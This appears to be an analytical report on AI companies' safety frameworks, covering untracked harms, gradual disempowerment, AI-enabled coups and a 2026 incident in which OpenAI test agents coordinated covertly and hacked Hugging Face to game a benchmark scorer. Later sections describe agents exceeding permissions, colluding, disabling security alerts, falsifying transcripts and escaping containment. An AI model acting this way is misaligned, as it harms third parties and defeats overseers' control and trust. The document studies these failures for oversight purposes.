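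A safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the change. He thought that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, and that the risk was hard to test before release and vaguer than the danger of a chemical or biological attack. Google's studies show that a company can test for manipulation before release if it is willing to recruit thousands of people, which weakens his claim about testing. But after nine studies it is still unclear what result would show that a model was dangerous, which supports his view that the risk is vague.

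Monitoring does suit some kinds of manipulation. An influence operation has to reach many people, so it may leave a pattern across accounts that no test of the model could show. The harm also usually builds gradually, which gives the company time to find the operators and end their access.

But OpenAI can monitor only the people who use its own services. A campaign that trained a small open-weight model to be persuasive would never appear in OpenAI's records. Testing OpenAI's models before release wouldn't stop that campaign either, which partly supports the company's view that society needs other remedies.

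However, provenance records, one of the remedies OpenAI suggested, look weak. They may help people recognise a faked video, but research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

Monitoring customers also doesn't protect against the company itself. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will and won't argue for. A developer could bias millions of conversations this way without any customer breaking a rule. Google's threshold doesn't clearly cover this either, since it treats manipulation as misuse of the model. An outside body would be better placed to check for it than the company's own monitoring team.

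### Do the criteria settle the question?

The case for tracking persuasion under OpenAI's five criteria is mixed. AI that can out-persuade experts in text, and do so at almost any scale, is probably "net new" compared with the tools of 2021. Researchers can measure persuasion well, but OpenAI asks for tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and no experiment has shown that persuasion tests do this. Persuasion does worst on the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, because people can change their minds again and most of the measured effect disappears within months. OpenAI could therefore reasonably decide not to track it.

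It is harder to explain why OpenAI left persuasion off its research list. OpenAI meant that list partly for dangers it couldn't yet measure rigorously, and a year later it described manipulation in very similar terms, as a new area where it was still developing an approach. The omission would make sense if manipulation could never cause severe harm, but OpenAI doesn't argue that in the framework. The list also still covers a small part of the danger, since its definition of long-range autonomy includes tricking people when a cyberattack requires it.

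Google could add manipulation without contradicting OpenAI on the facts. It recommends only moderate security for manipulation because the harm is slow and social defences are viable. Those are also good reasons to leave manipulation out under OpenAI's fifth criterion. But Google has no such criterion, and it is willing to set a threshold before it knows how to tell when a model has crossed it.

The companies therefore disagree mostly about what a list is for. OpenAI reserves its main list for dangers with mature tests and safeguards, and Anthropic used a similar standard when it left persuasion out in 2025. Google also lists dangers that it wants to learn how to test. Google's approach has had better results so far, because its researchers have published a method that other companies can use. But a threshold that nobody can yet apply gives the public little protection. If Google still can't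 say what would count as crossing it after several more generations of models, OpenAI's decision will look more reasonable.

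## Which harms do the selection rules leave out?

OpenAI considered persuasion closely before dropping it. Many other harms don't get close consideration because they clearly fail at least one of OpenAI's five criteria. Google and Anthropic use looser rules but leave out many of the same harms.

A harm is *untracked* if a safety framework has no threshold for it, *handled* if another policy, test or team deals with it, and *unexamined* only if nobody studies it at all. It is much harder to show that a harm is unexamined than that it is untracked. Critics of the frameworks sometimes conclude that an untracked harm is unexamined without checking what else the companies do.

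### What do the criteria exclude?

The requirement that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable" excludes slow harms that people could correct along the way. If a model gives worse legal advice to people who write in a second language, for instance, its developer can retrain it once somebody notices. OpenAI can exclude a gradual harm under this requirement only if it also believes that a remedy exists.

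The "net new" rule excludes harms that people could already cause on the same scale with the tools of 2021. Employers could already use software to reject large numbers of job applicants unfairly, so discrimination in hiring would probably not qualify unless AI made it much worse. Fraud is harder to classify, because in 2021 a single criminal could not hold thousands of convincing conversations at once.

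The "measurable" criterion probably excludes the most harms. A test can show that a model can do an accountant's work, but the number of accountants who lose their jobs depends on prices, regulations and employers' decisions. Google would have similar trouble with job losses because it defines its critical levels by the abilities a model needs to cause harm, and no level of accounting ability marks the point at which unemployment becomes severe.

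Anthropic doesn't require a danger to be measurable, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes the destabilisation of global systems. A slow danger could therefore qualify under its rules, but Anthropic hasn't set a separate threshold for one.

### How much does OpenAI's framework cover?

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) tried to count what OpenAI leaves out. They matched OpenAI's categories to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from academic papers and research reports into 24 subdomains. They found that the framework calls for testing in only three subdomains and for research in another three. They conclude that OpenAI gives lower priority to 21 of the 24.

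OpenAI also runs tests that the framework doesn't require. Coggins and colleagues list those it ran on its o3 and o4-mini models, including tests for hallucinations, bias and the identification of people in images. The first two rows of the table follow their classification. The other three roughly match the remaining 18 subdomains to that list and to the other work OpenAI mentions in its framework.

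| What OpenAI does | Subdomains | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for some testing in the framework | Cyberattacks and weapons; dangerous capabilities; governance failure | 3 |
| Calls for research in the framework | Competitive dynamics; AI pursuing its own goals; lack of capability or robustness | 3 |
| Ran related tests outside the framework | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups; loss of privacy; security weaknesses; false information | 6 |
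| Has related rules, research or investigations | Influence at scale; fraud; pollution of the information ecosystem; overreliance | 4 |
| No clear match | Loss of human agency; concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; environmental harm; lack of interpretability; AI welfare; interactions among AI systems | 8 |

So ten of the 18 subdomains missing from the framework are at least partly handled elsewhere. The harms in the last row are absent from two sources about one company, but someone may still examine them. For example, Anthropic plans to use interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, when it checks its own models.

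The number of subdomains also depends on where the repository's compilers drew the boundaries. They put cyberattacks and every kind of weapon into one subdomain. If they had split it into cyber, biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological, explosive, and autonomous weapons, there would be 29 subdomains and OpenAI would call for testing in five. Its coverage would rise from 12.5% to 17% with no additional tests. Some of the matches between tests and subdomains are also debatable. Coggins and colleagues count governance failure as partly covered because OpenAI tests for self-improvement, which could outpace human oversight, but those tests evaluate models rather than governments.

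More importantly, the count gives every subdomain the same weight, so environmental harm counts as much as all weapons and cyberattacks together. The result is good evidence that OpenAI's list is narrow, which the company doesn't deny, but it doesn't measure how much of the total harm the list misses.

Coggins and colleagues also graded how strongly the framework pushes OpenAI to act, using affordance theory, which studies how objects encourage, allow or prevent actions. They concluded that the framework "requests" some tests but "demands" none, partly because OpenAI's chief executive can bypass them. They point out that the framework is physically just a PDF file. Hardly any voluntary policy could "demand" anything by that standard, so this finding is more useful as a criticism of self-regulation than of OpenAI's choice of dangers.

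They also argue that an AI ability can enable severe harm without being measurable, net new, or instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI would agree, since it created its research list for dangers that don't yet meet the criteria. But each item on that list is something a single model can do or tends to do, such as hiding its abilities or helping to build a nuclear weapon. A danger that comes from millions of people using many different models has no obvious place on either list.

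### When another policy isn't enough

Harm to ordinary users is an example of a danger that OpenAI addresses but does not track. In the framework it published on 15 April 2025, the company said it was studying how its models affect users' emotional well-being. Later that month, it released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering.

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in the same month, and the April 2025 list of tests for them includes none specifically for flattery or emotional dependence, though OpenAI may have added some since. If OpenAI checked the GPT-4o update in a similar way, the update could have passed every test and still had this fault. The company was studying the general problem, but research doesn't stop a release unless someone turns it into a test and decides what result is unacceptable.

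Even flattery from a chatbot may be dangerous for someone who is delusional or suicidal. Coggins and colleagues cite news reports that allege a connection between chatbots and several deaths, including a report on the parental controls that OpenAI planned after a teenager's suicide. The researchers link these deaths to persuasion, for which OpenAI had rated an earlier model, o1, as "Medium". The link is weak, because a model's rating doesn't show why a particular conversation went badly.

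Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and conversations like these contribute to one death a year per million users (a hypothetical rate, not an estimate). They would contribute to 1,200 deaths a year, with no single catastrophic event. After two years the total would be 2,400, enough to count as "thousands" under OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

The company would struggle to detect these deaths. Suppose also that 100 in every million users would die by suicide each year anyway, so the chatbot would raise the rate to 101 per million. Researchers would need to follow about 1.6 billion people in each of two groups for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Even if the company randomly gave half its users the flattering version and the other half a safer one, it would have only about a 41% chance of finding the difference, and it would also need to know which users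 had died.

OpenAI also couldn't count on learning from the first cases, because it is rarely possible to prove from a single case that a chatbot caused a death. It can test something easier, such as how its model answers a simulated user in crisis. Like the virology exams, this test is a proxy, and a better score doesn't show how many lives the company has saved. But OpenAI's framework sets a threshold for biology and not for this harm, so a worrying biology result has consequences that the company set out in advance.

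### Could people lose control gradually?

The table's last row includes loss of human agency and concentration of power. Both matter a great deal to researchers who think safety frameworks focus too heavily on sudden disasters.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks. An existential risk could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. An accumulative risk builds as smaller disruptions gradually weaken society, until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. That shock might be modest, perhaps a financial panic that healthier institutions would have survived.

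If Kasirzadeh is right, misinformation, surveillance and job losses can contribute to existential risk, though researchers usually put them in a separate category. Each harm might not end civilisation alone, but together they could make it much less able to withstand the next crisis.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could lose control slowly, without a final shock. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore need people to make things and to buy them. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, where soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

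AI could remove this dependence. If it did most of the work, workers would earn much less, and governments could raise most of their revenue by taxing AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers have less reason to listen to their citizens. This could happen even if every model did as it was told, because companies that keep people in charge may lose business to faster and cheaper competitors that don't.

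Tests of individual models would miss such a change. Suppose that each new model, once in wide use, reduces people's share of important business decisions by 3%. After 30 models, people would make only about 40% of those decisions (0.97<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.40). No single release would look like a catastrophe, and each company could truthfully say that its customers had chosen to delegate the work.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain wealthy but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could look like an economic boom, so rising incomes would be weak evidence that people were still in control.

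This danger could meet two of OpenAI's criteria. AI that replaces nearly all human work would be net new, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right that the loss of influence would be effectively irreversible, it would count as irremediable despite being slow. Measurement is the bigger obstacle. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as involving many AI systems and no single defining event. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, as society adopts AI.

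The probability is also very uncertain. Kulveit and colleagues report one estimate, from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. That is a personal judgement, and there are no records like those of past epidemics to check it against.

### Wouldn't people resist?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people would notice their loss of influence and do something about it. He says Kulveit and Kasirzadeh consider only feedback that makes matters worse and describe societies that slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In his view, they treat technology as the main force in history and people as largely passive.

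Jedlička argues, partly from the history of weapons, that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it, a metaphor he takes from the historian Alex Roland. People also react to what they expect a technology to do, much as customers can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. Workers and voters might therefore act against AI long before it could replace them. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break caused by the expectation of advanced AI.

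This is a good reason to doubt that current trends will continue smoothly for decades. But Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss attempts to resist. They argue that a remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens, people keep their incomes but depend on a state that no longer needs them. AI companies can also use their wealth to lobby against restrictions, and a country that limits AI may fall behind one that doesn't.

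If Jedlička is right, resistance makes a quiet, steady decline less likely, but it could also be dangerous. He expects AI to provoke serious social conflict, and says this conflict may cause some of the worst disruption.

Governments and companies could already measure parts of the problem. Statistical offices track labour's share of national income. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision, how many major corporate decisions they make, and how deep people's relationships with them become. AI companies may learn a good deal about these from their own records. None of these measures would show when people had lost too much influence, and Kulveit and colleagues list finding such tipping points as an open research question. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

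The frameworks touch on people losing their role in important activities in one place. Anthropic tracks whether models could replace all of its researchers, which would be such a loss, but it does so mainly because research might then go too fast.

### Could someone use AI to seize power?

Concentration of power can also be deliberate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group take over a country, even an established democracy. It identifies the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to try.

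Even a dictator needs other people to fight and govern, and those people can refuse. Replacing them with AI systems would remove this check. Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could insist that military robots obey him personally. The chief executive of an AI company could have its AI workforce build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to later generations until the armed forces began to use them. A few officials could also keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for hacking, propaganda and political strategy.

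One person might then command an enormous AI workforce. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest AI company could have computing power of about 10<sup>23</sup> operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies of its AI. This estimate is rough, with a 10,000-fold range, but even one million is more than the staff of most governments.

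All of this depends on AI far more capable than the models of early 2025. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to attempt a coup, but they argue that a leader who isn't looking for power might still take it if an easy opportunity arose. Removing such opportunities could therefore prevent many coups, even if a determined leader could get round the safeguards.

A coup of this kind fits some of OpenAI's criteria well. A coup by one person with almost no human supporters would be new, and it might be impossible to reverse. The main difficulty is that a bloodless coup might not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because it might cause few casualties and little economic damage on the day, however badly the new ruler behaved afterwards.

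Measurement is difficult too. A company can test whether a model is good at hacking or planning. It might also find a secret loyalty through an alignment audit, which looks for hidden objectives, though Davidson and colleagues think such loyalties could be very hard to detect. But no test of a model can show that too few people control it. To find that out, a company would have to examine its own access rules and management.

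AI developers have given this danger some attention. As part of its plan for automated research, Anthropic intends to use AI to search its development logs for worrying behaviour by human insiders, and for training that doesn't match the published principles meant to shape its models. A thorough search might catch an executive trying to insert a secret loyalty. OpenAI says its approach to Critical abilities will have to withstand malicious actors both inside and outside the company.

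The people these safeguards must restrain also have considerable power over them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the risk reports and propose policy changes, which the board must approve. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without its advice. The board can reverse those decisions, but only if it finds out in time and is willing to confront the chief executive.

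AI companies have even less control over a government that misuses their models. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies write limits into their contracts with governments. They also want governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers and to ensure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. A company can refuse a bad contract, but it can't control how a government buys military AI or who directs it.

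Safeguards against the tracked dangers can make this one worse. To stop terrorists and criminals from misusing its best model, a company may limit access to a small group. Davidson and colleagues warn that leaders could cite security to demand exclusive access. They suggest that when a public release would be too dangerous, the company should share general-purpose strategic abilities with many people inside the company, with its auditors, and with both the executive and legislative branches of government. That would give outsiders a better chance of noticing a plot, but it would also give thieves more people to target.

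## What do tests of single capabilities miss?

A company can track the right danger and still be surprised by it. In a typical capability test, one copy of a model works on one kind of task because the testers told it to. A high score shows that the model has the ability, but not whether it would use it unasked. The score also doesn't show what the model could do by combining that ability with others, or by working with hundreds of other copies. All of these gaps mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

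### Ability and behaviour

Testers measure ability by asking a model to break into a system and counting how often it succeeds. To measure propensity, they have to give it ordinary work and see whether it takes an opportunity to misbehave. A more capable model can be less inclined to misbehave. Astra, for example, was a better hacker than GPT-5.6 Sol but less inclined to attack the security systems around it.

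OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes the company's current tests of behaviour. They check whether agents (models that use tools to work through a task in steps) get around explicit restrictions, conceal problems from users, take destructive actions or exceed their permissions. OpenAI often turns new kinds of failure into fixed tests and tracks the results from one model to the next.

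Rare misbehaviour is the hardest to find this way. If a model behaves well in all of 3,000 test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as one run in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. A company that then launched 30,000 agents could see 30 of them misbehave. So OpenAI also monitors its models at work and uses other AI agents as auditors, which keep changing a task until the model being tested misbehaves. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials to finish a job, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

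Some of these failures don't look like defiance. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A test of hacking skill wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the agent's mistake was misreading an instruction.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, though it does not always behave better. OpenAI found that the models most inclined to reason about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the tests made those models look worse than they were. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models even where they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

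### Abilities that are more dangerous together

Many harmful plans need several abilities at once. A long cyberattack, for instance, takes hacking skill, the persistence to recover from mistakes, and the stealth to avoid discovery. A company that tests these abilities separately may find none at a worrying level, even though a model with all three could carry out the attack.

Reliability over a long task makes a particularly large difference. If an attack has 50 steps and every step has to succeed, a model that completes each step 90% of the time will finish the attack about once in 200 attempts, while one that completes each step 98% of the time will finish more than a third of its attempts. A test of single steps would show only a modest improvement, from 90% to 98%. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so the actual gap would be smaller, but a short test would still understate it.

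Google's framework covers combinations of abilities along the paths to harm that Google has foreseen. Google also expects to assess abilities that matter in every field, such as reasoning and tool use. But a model with modest abilities in many areas could still stay below every capability level if Google hadn't foreseen the path to harm that they make possible together.

OpenAI had difficulty with the combination of hacking skill and long-range autonomy, which it had already identified as a threat to its own controls. Cyber was on its tracked list and had a defined threshold, but long-range autonomy was on the research list, which has no thresholds.

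### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

This became a practical problem in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach OpenAI's High level in cyber. OpenAI is supposed to apply several protections at that level, including safeguards against a model acting deceptively or against its developers' intentions while the company uses it heavily for internal work. Safety experts accused OpenAI of leaving out those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*).

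OpenAI replied that it hadn't needed them. On its reading, the requirement applies only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that autonomy. The critics thought the High cyber rating was enough to trigger the requirement.

Both readings have some support elsewhere in the framework. OpenAI's own explanation of the danger concerns a model with both abilities, and it makes sense to worry less about a model that hacks well but loses track of its plan after an hour. But OpenAI generally requires a report on safeguards against a model's own harmful actions once the model reaches High in *any* tracked category, as GPT-5.3-Codex had.

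OpenAI's reading is defensible, but it makes a weak rule because a safeguard then depends on an ability for which the company has set no threshold. Without a threshold, "has not demonstrated" could mean that a model failed a good test or that nobody had a good test. A cautious company would have treated the second case as a reason to apply the safeguards. The critics' reading avoids this problem at the High level because it depends only on the cyber result, though it would also require safeguards for some models that pose little danger on their own.

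### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing cyber ability with ExploitGym when the incident happened. In this benchmark, an agent has to exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a flag as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it had no plans to release.

OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began communicating on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also got into other outside systems, including those of a customer of the cloud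 company Modal Labs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The agents were trying to cheat. An unintended fault in the benchmark had made many of their tasks impossible, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company* (Small, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were searching for answers online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal an answer key.

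On either account, the agents attacked another company to get a better test result and had no evident wish to harm it. This is only partly reassuring, because many of them recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. The attack was also unnecessary, because the agents already had flags that would have passed the test. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

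The evidence for the conclusion about motive is substantial but incomplete. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to it. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. This was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. OpenAI could redact confidential information, but the investigators say they disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

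OpenAI had several warnings. Axios reported that on 27 June a security tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by agents, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI began treating trouble with an internal service as a security incident, according to the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The runs that led to the attack began two days later. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reported that OpenAI also traced the underlying behaviour to May and concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) as of security.

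The most serious gap was in monitoring. Constantin, citing OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that the company wasn't monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Better monitoring might well have caught the problem early, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning and on the message board.

The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that the incident revived the February dispute. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI could no longer argue that they lacked long-range autonomy. The incident doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, because the July models were newer. But it shows the weakness of requiring proof of autonomy before protecting against a model's own conduct, since OpenAI learned from the incident itself how long its models could act without direction.

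### What changes when agents work together?

An ordinary benchmark treats each agent as a separate attempt and averages the results. That average means little once agents share what they find. If each of 1,200 agents has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of making a useful discovery, the average success rate is 0.1%. But there is a 70% chance that at least one agent succeeds, and if the agents share a message board, the others can use the discovery.

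The agents in July also organised themselves. One became an organiser and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Others passed parts of their work on to further agents. Wijk and colleagues looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with this organiser. The agents also developed rules for stopping or vetoing one another's projects.

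Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the others. The group reached milestones that the investigators judged no agent could have reached alone. A test of one agent would have underestimated the group's ability and would not have shown that an agent might accept a worse score for the group's benefit.

OpenAI can't solve the problem by always running agents alone, because large groups are useful. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. At that scale, agents take a great many actions that no person looks at individually.

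OpenAI now tests for what it calls unauthorised coordination, which is when an agent carries out requests from other agents that it shouldn't. This is sensible, because an agent that refused such requests would have been much harder to recruit in July. But OpenAI's description covers only agents that follow requests, and someone also needs to test whether an agent would start a message board or organise the others. That probably requires running large groups of agents together for days, under containment strong enough for whatever the group turns out to be able to do.

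Investigations after an incident can fill some of the gap. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators should establish, including whether copies of a model colluded or deceived people, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. METR also wants investigators to look for the training that encouraged the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, by which time the company may be training the next model.

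### Was cyber the right danger to watch?

In one respect, the incident supports the companies' decision to track cyber threats. The danger proved real in the same year that an OpenAI model first reached High, although the break-in fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

The companies were less well prepared for the source of the attack. Cyber thresholds mostly concern a person who uses a model to attack others, and many of the safeguards filter requests or check customers. The Hugging Face attack involved no malicious customer. OpenAI described "dangerous actions that no human directed", which happened while the company was measuring the ability that made them possible.

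Eighteen months earlier, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had warned about this general problem. It compares the usual AI testing with crash tests for cars, which make sense because a car mainly endangers people after it is sold. But a powerful model can do harm before release if someone steals it, employees misuse it or it pursues its own aims during training or internal use, and testing it just before release can't prevent those harms. METR recommended testing for dangerous abilities earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest, along with better internal monitoring, stronger security and more openness about unreleased models.

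The July incident supports most of this, but it complicates the advice about earlier testing. A company tests a model's abilities to learn how strongly to contain it, but it also has to contain the model during the test. If it bases that containment on a guess about the model's abilities, as OpenAI did, the first failure may happen during the test itself. It is safer to assume that a new model is at least somewhat more capable than its predecessor and to build the containment for that.

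Supporters of capability testing can argue that companies should plan for the worst that a model's abilities allow, because propensity is too hard to measure and a model that can't hack won't hack anyone unasked. In July, several safety experts told Nolan that the internal model appeared to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, which requires a halt to development. If OpenAI had recognised this sooner, a capability threshold alone might have prevented the attack.

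This is the best argument for keeping capability at the centre of the frameworks. It holds only if the company measures the ability in time and the threshold is clear, and neither was true here. The founder of the Midas Project thought the plain reading was that the model had reached Critical, but conceded that the definition's reference to flaws "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating. Treating every capable model as hostile would also be very impractical, since the company wants its staff to use these models for real work.

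OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups the company's planned remedies under four headings: security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't think better capability tests are the main answer.

### How the frameworks now treat propensity

Google's framework comes closest to addressing the problem in its level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level through its abilities, but Google will accept the risk if safeguards have reduced it enough, or if Google judges that the model is very unlikely to have the behavioural tendencies that would make it dangerous.

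The second option needs particularly strong evidence because the abilities that bring a model to this level also make tests of its behaviour least trustworthy. Google can also look at past incidents and may add monitoring of the model's reasoning, which would be safer than relying on a clean test record.

Google requires this judgement before public release and before high-risk internal use, but not before further development. It's unclear whether an evaluation like the one at OpenAI would count as high-risk internal use. If it counted as development, Google could run it without first deciding that the risk was acceptable, although Google might still detect the danger through its periodic assessments of internal use.

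Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems is based on a model's access to sensitive assets as well as its abilities, which describes the danger better than a test score alone. But the agents at OpenAI weren't supposed to have access to anything important, so such a threshold works only if the company counts the access a model could obtain as well as the access it is permitted.

OpenAI still has no tracked category for misaligned models, but its legal framework from May 2026 defines loss of control as risks from being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes cases in which a model evades its developer's controls, so it covers the July incident, which does not fit well under the Preparedness Framework's account of cyber misuse.

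The larger change came in November 2026, when OpenAI set out how it protects models at three stages. 日本時事新聞's summary shows how the emphasis moves as a model leaves isolation:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and research in isolation | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, Slack, source code and internal systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
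| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it widely | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of suspicious use afterwards |

OpenAI relies on containment during research because it doesn't believe alignment alone can yet prevent harm, and because a model in training hasn't finished its safety training. Before staff can use the model outside isolation, OpenAI has to test its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of past coding work to show how the new model behaves.

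With these reviews, a worrying pattern of behaviour can in principle keep a model from leaving the research stage. Under the older framework, a result in biology or cyber could trigger safeguards, but such a pattern had no threshold of its own. OpenAI hasn't published what rate of misbehaviour would be too high, though, so outsiders can't predict what would fail a review.

An incident on 20 September gives some idea of how well the new monitoring works. An agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. This was far better than in July, when the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted for days.

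OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That doesn't shorten the time people take to decide, which probably accounted for most of the delay in September. But OpenAI now also stops the work automatically if its monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet.

Outsiders will soon be able to check some of this. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026). In the same month, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, is to examine four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

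- Training didn't give models a reason to subvert their developers' controls.
- Demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about it, OpenAI would be able to detect that reasoning.

None of these would be enough alone. A model might pass every test because it recognised them as tests, but it would be harder for it to also keep a clean record over months of real work with its reasoning open to inspection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, but it can't have Apollo withhold a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

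## Would a wider list be better?

A longer list could help fill these gaps, depending on how much work it takes to evaluate each added danger and how many people can do that work.

### What does each extra danger cost?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) explains why the company wanted a "relatively compact" list. To find the worst a model can do, testers fine-tune it or write special prompts for one kind of misuse at a time. Each category needs its own specialists and safeguards, and narrow safeguards disrupt ordinary use less than broad ones do. OpenAI sought the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover every catastrophe it could reasonably envision. A danger could therefore stay off the list if causing it would require an ability already on the list.

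Companies publish little about how much time and staff their tests take. The most useful figures come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act for makers of the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, with a statement from the independent experts who led the drafting. These experts suggest giving an evaluation team at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. A suitable tester would have a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, have worked in the field for three years, or have developed a recognised evaluation method.

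At that pace, four teams could test for four dangers in four weeks. The same teams would need 24 weeks to cover all 24 subdomains of the MIT risk repository, and by then the first results would be 20 weeks old. This estimate also assumes that teams could work outside their expertise, for example that virologists could test for fraud and then for environmental damage.

Hiring more teams may not be easy. Companies that sign the Code must normally use independent evaluators as well as their own. They can proceed without independent evaluators if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified, so the drafters evidently thought this might happen. The drafters also described the market for top technical experts willing to work in government as "extremely tight".

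Spreading the same staff over more dangers can make every test too shallow. Suppose a company has 1,000 hours to test each new model, and every 100 hours spent on a danger halves the chance of missing a dangerous ability. If the company divides its time equally among three dangers, it has about a 10% chance of missing each one. If it divides its time among 24, the chance rises to about 75%.

That doesn't yet make the short list better, because a company that tests for three dangers misses the other 21 completely. If all 24 were equally severe, the long list would prevent more harm. The short list does better only if its three dangers are on average at least 2.7 times as severe as the others.

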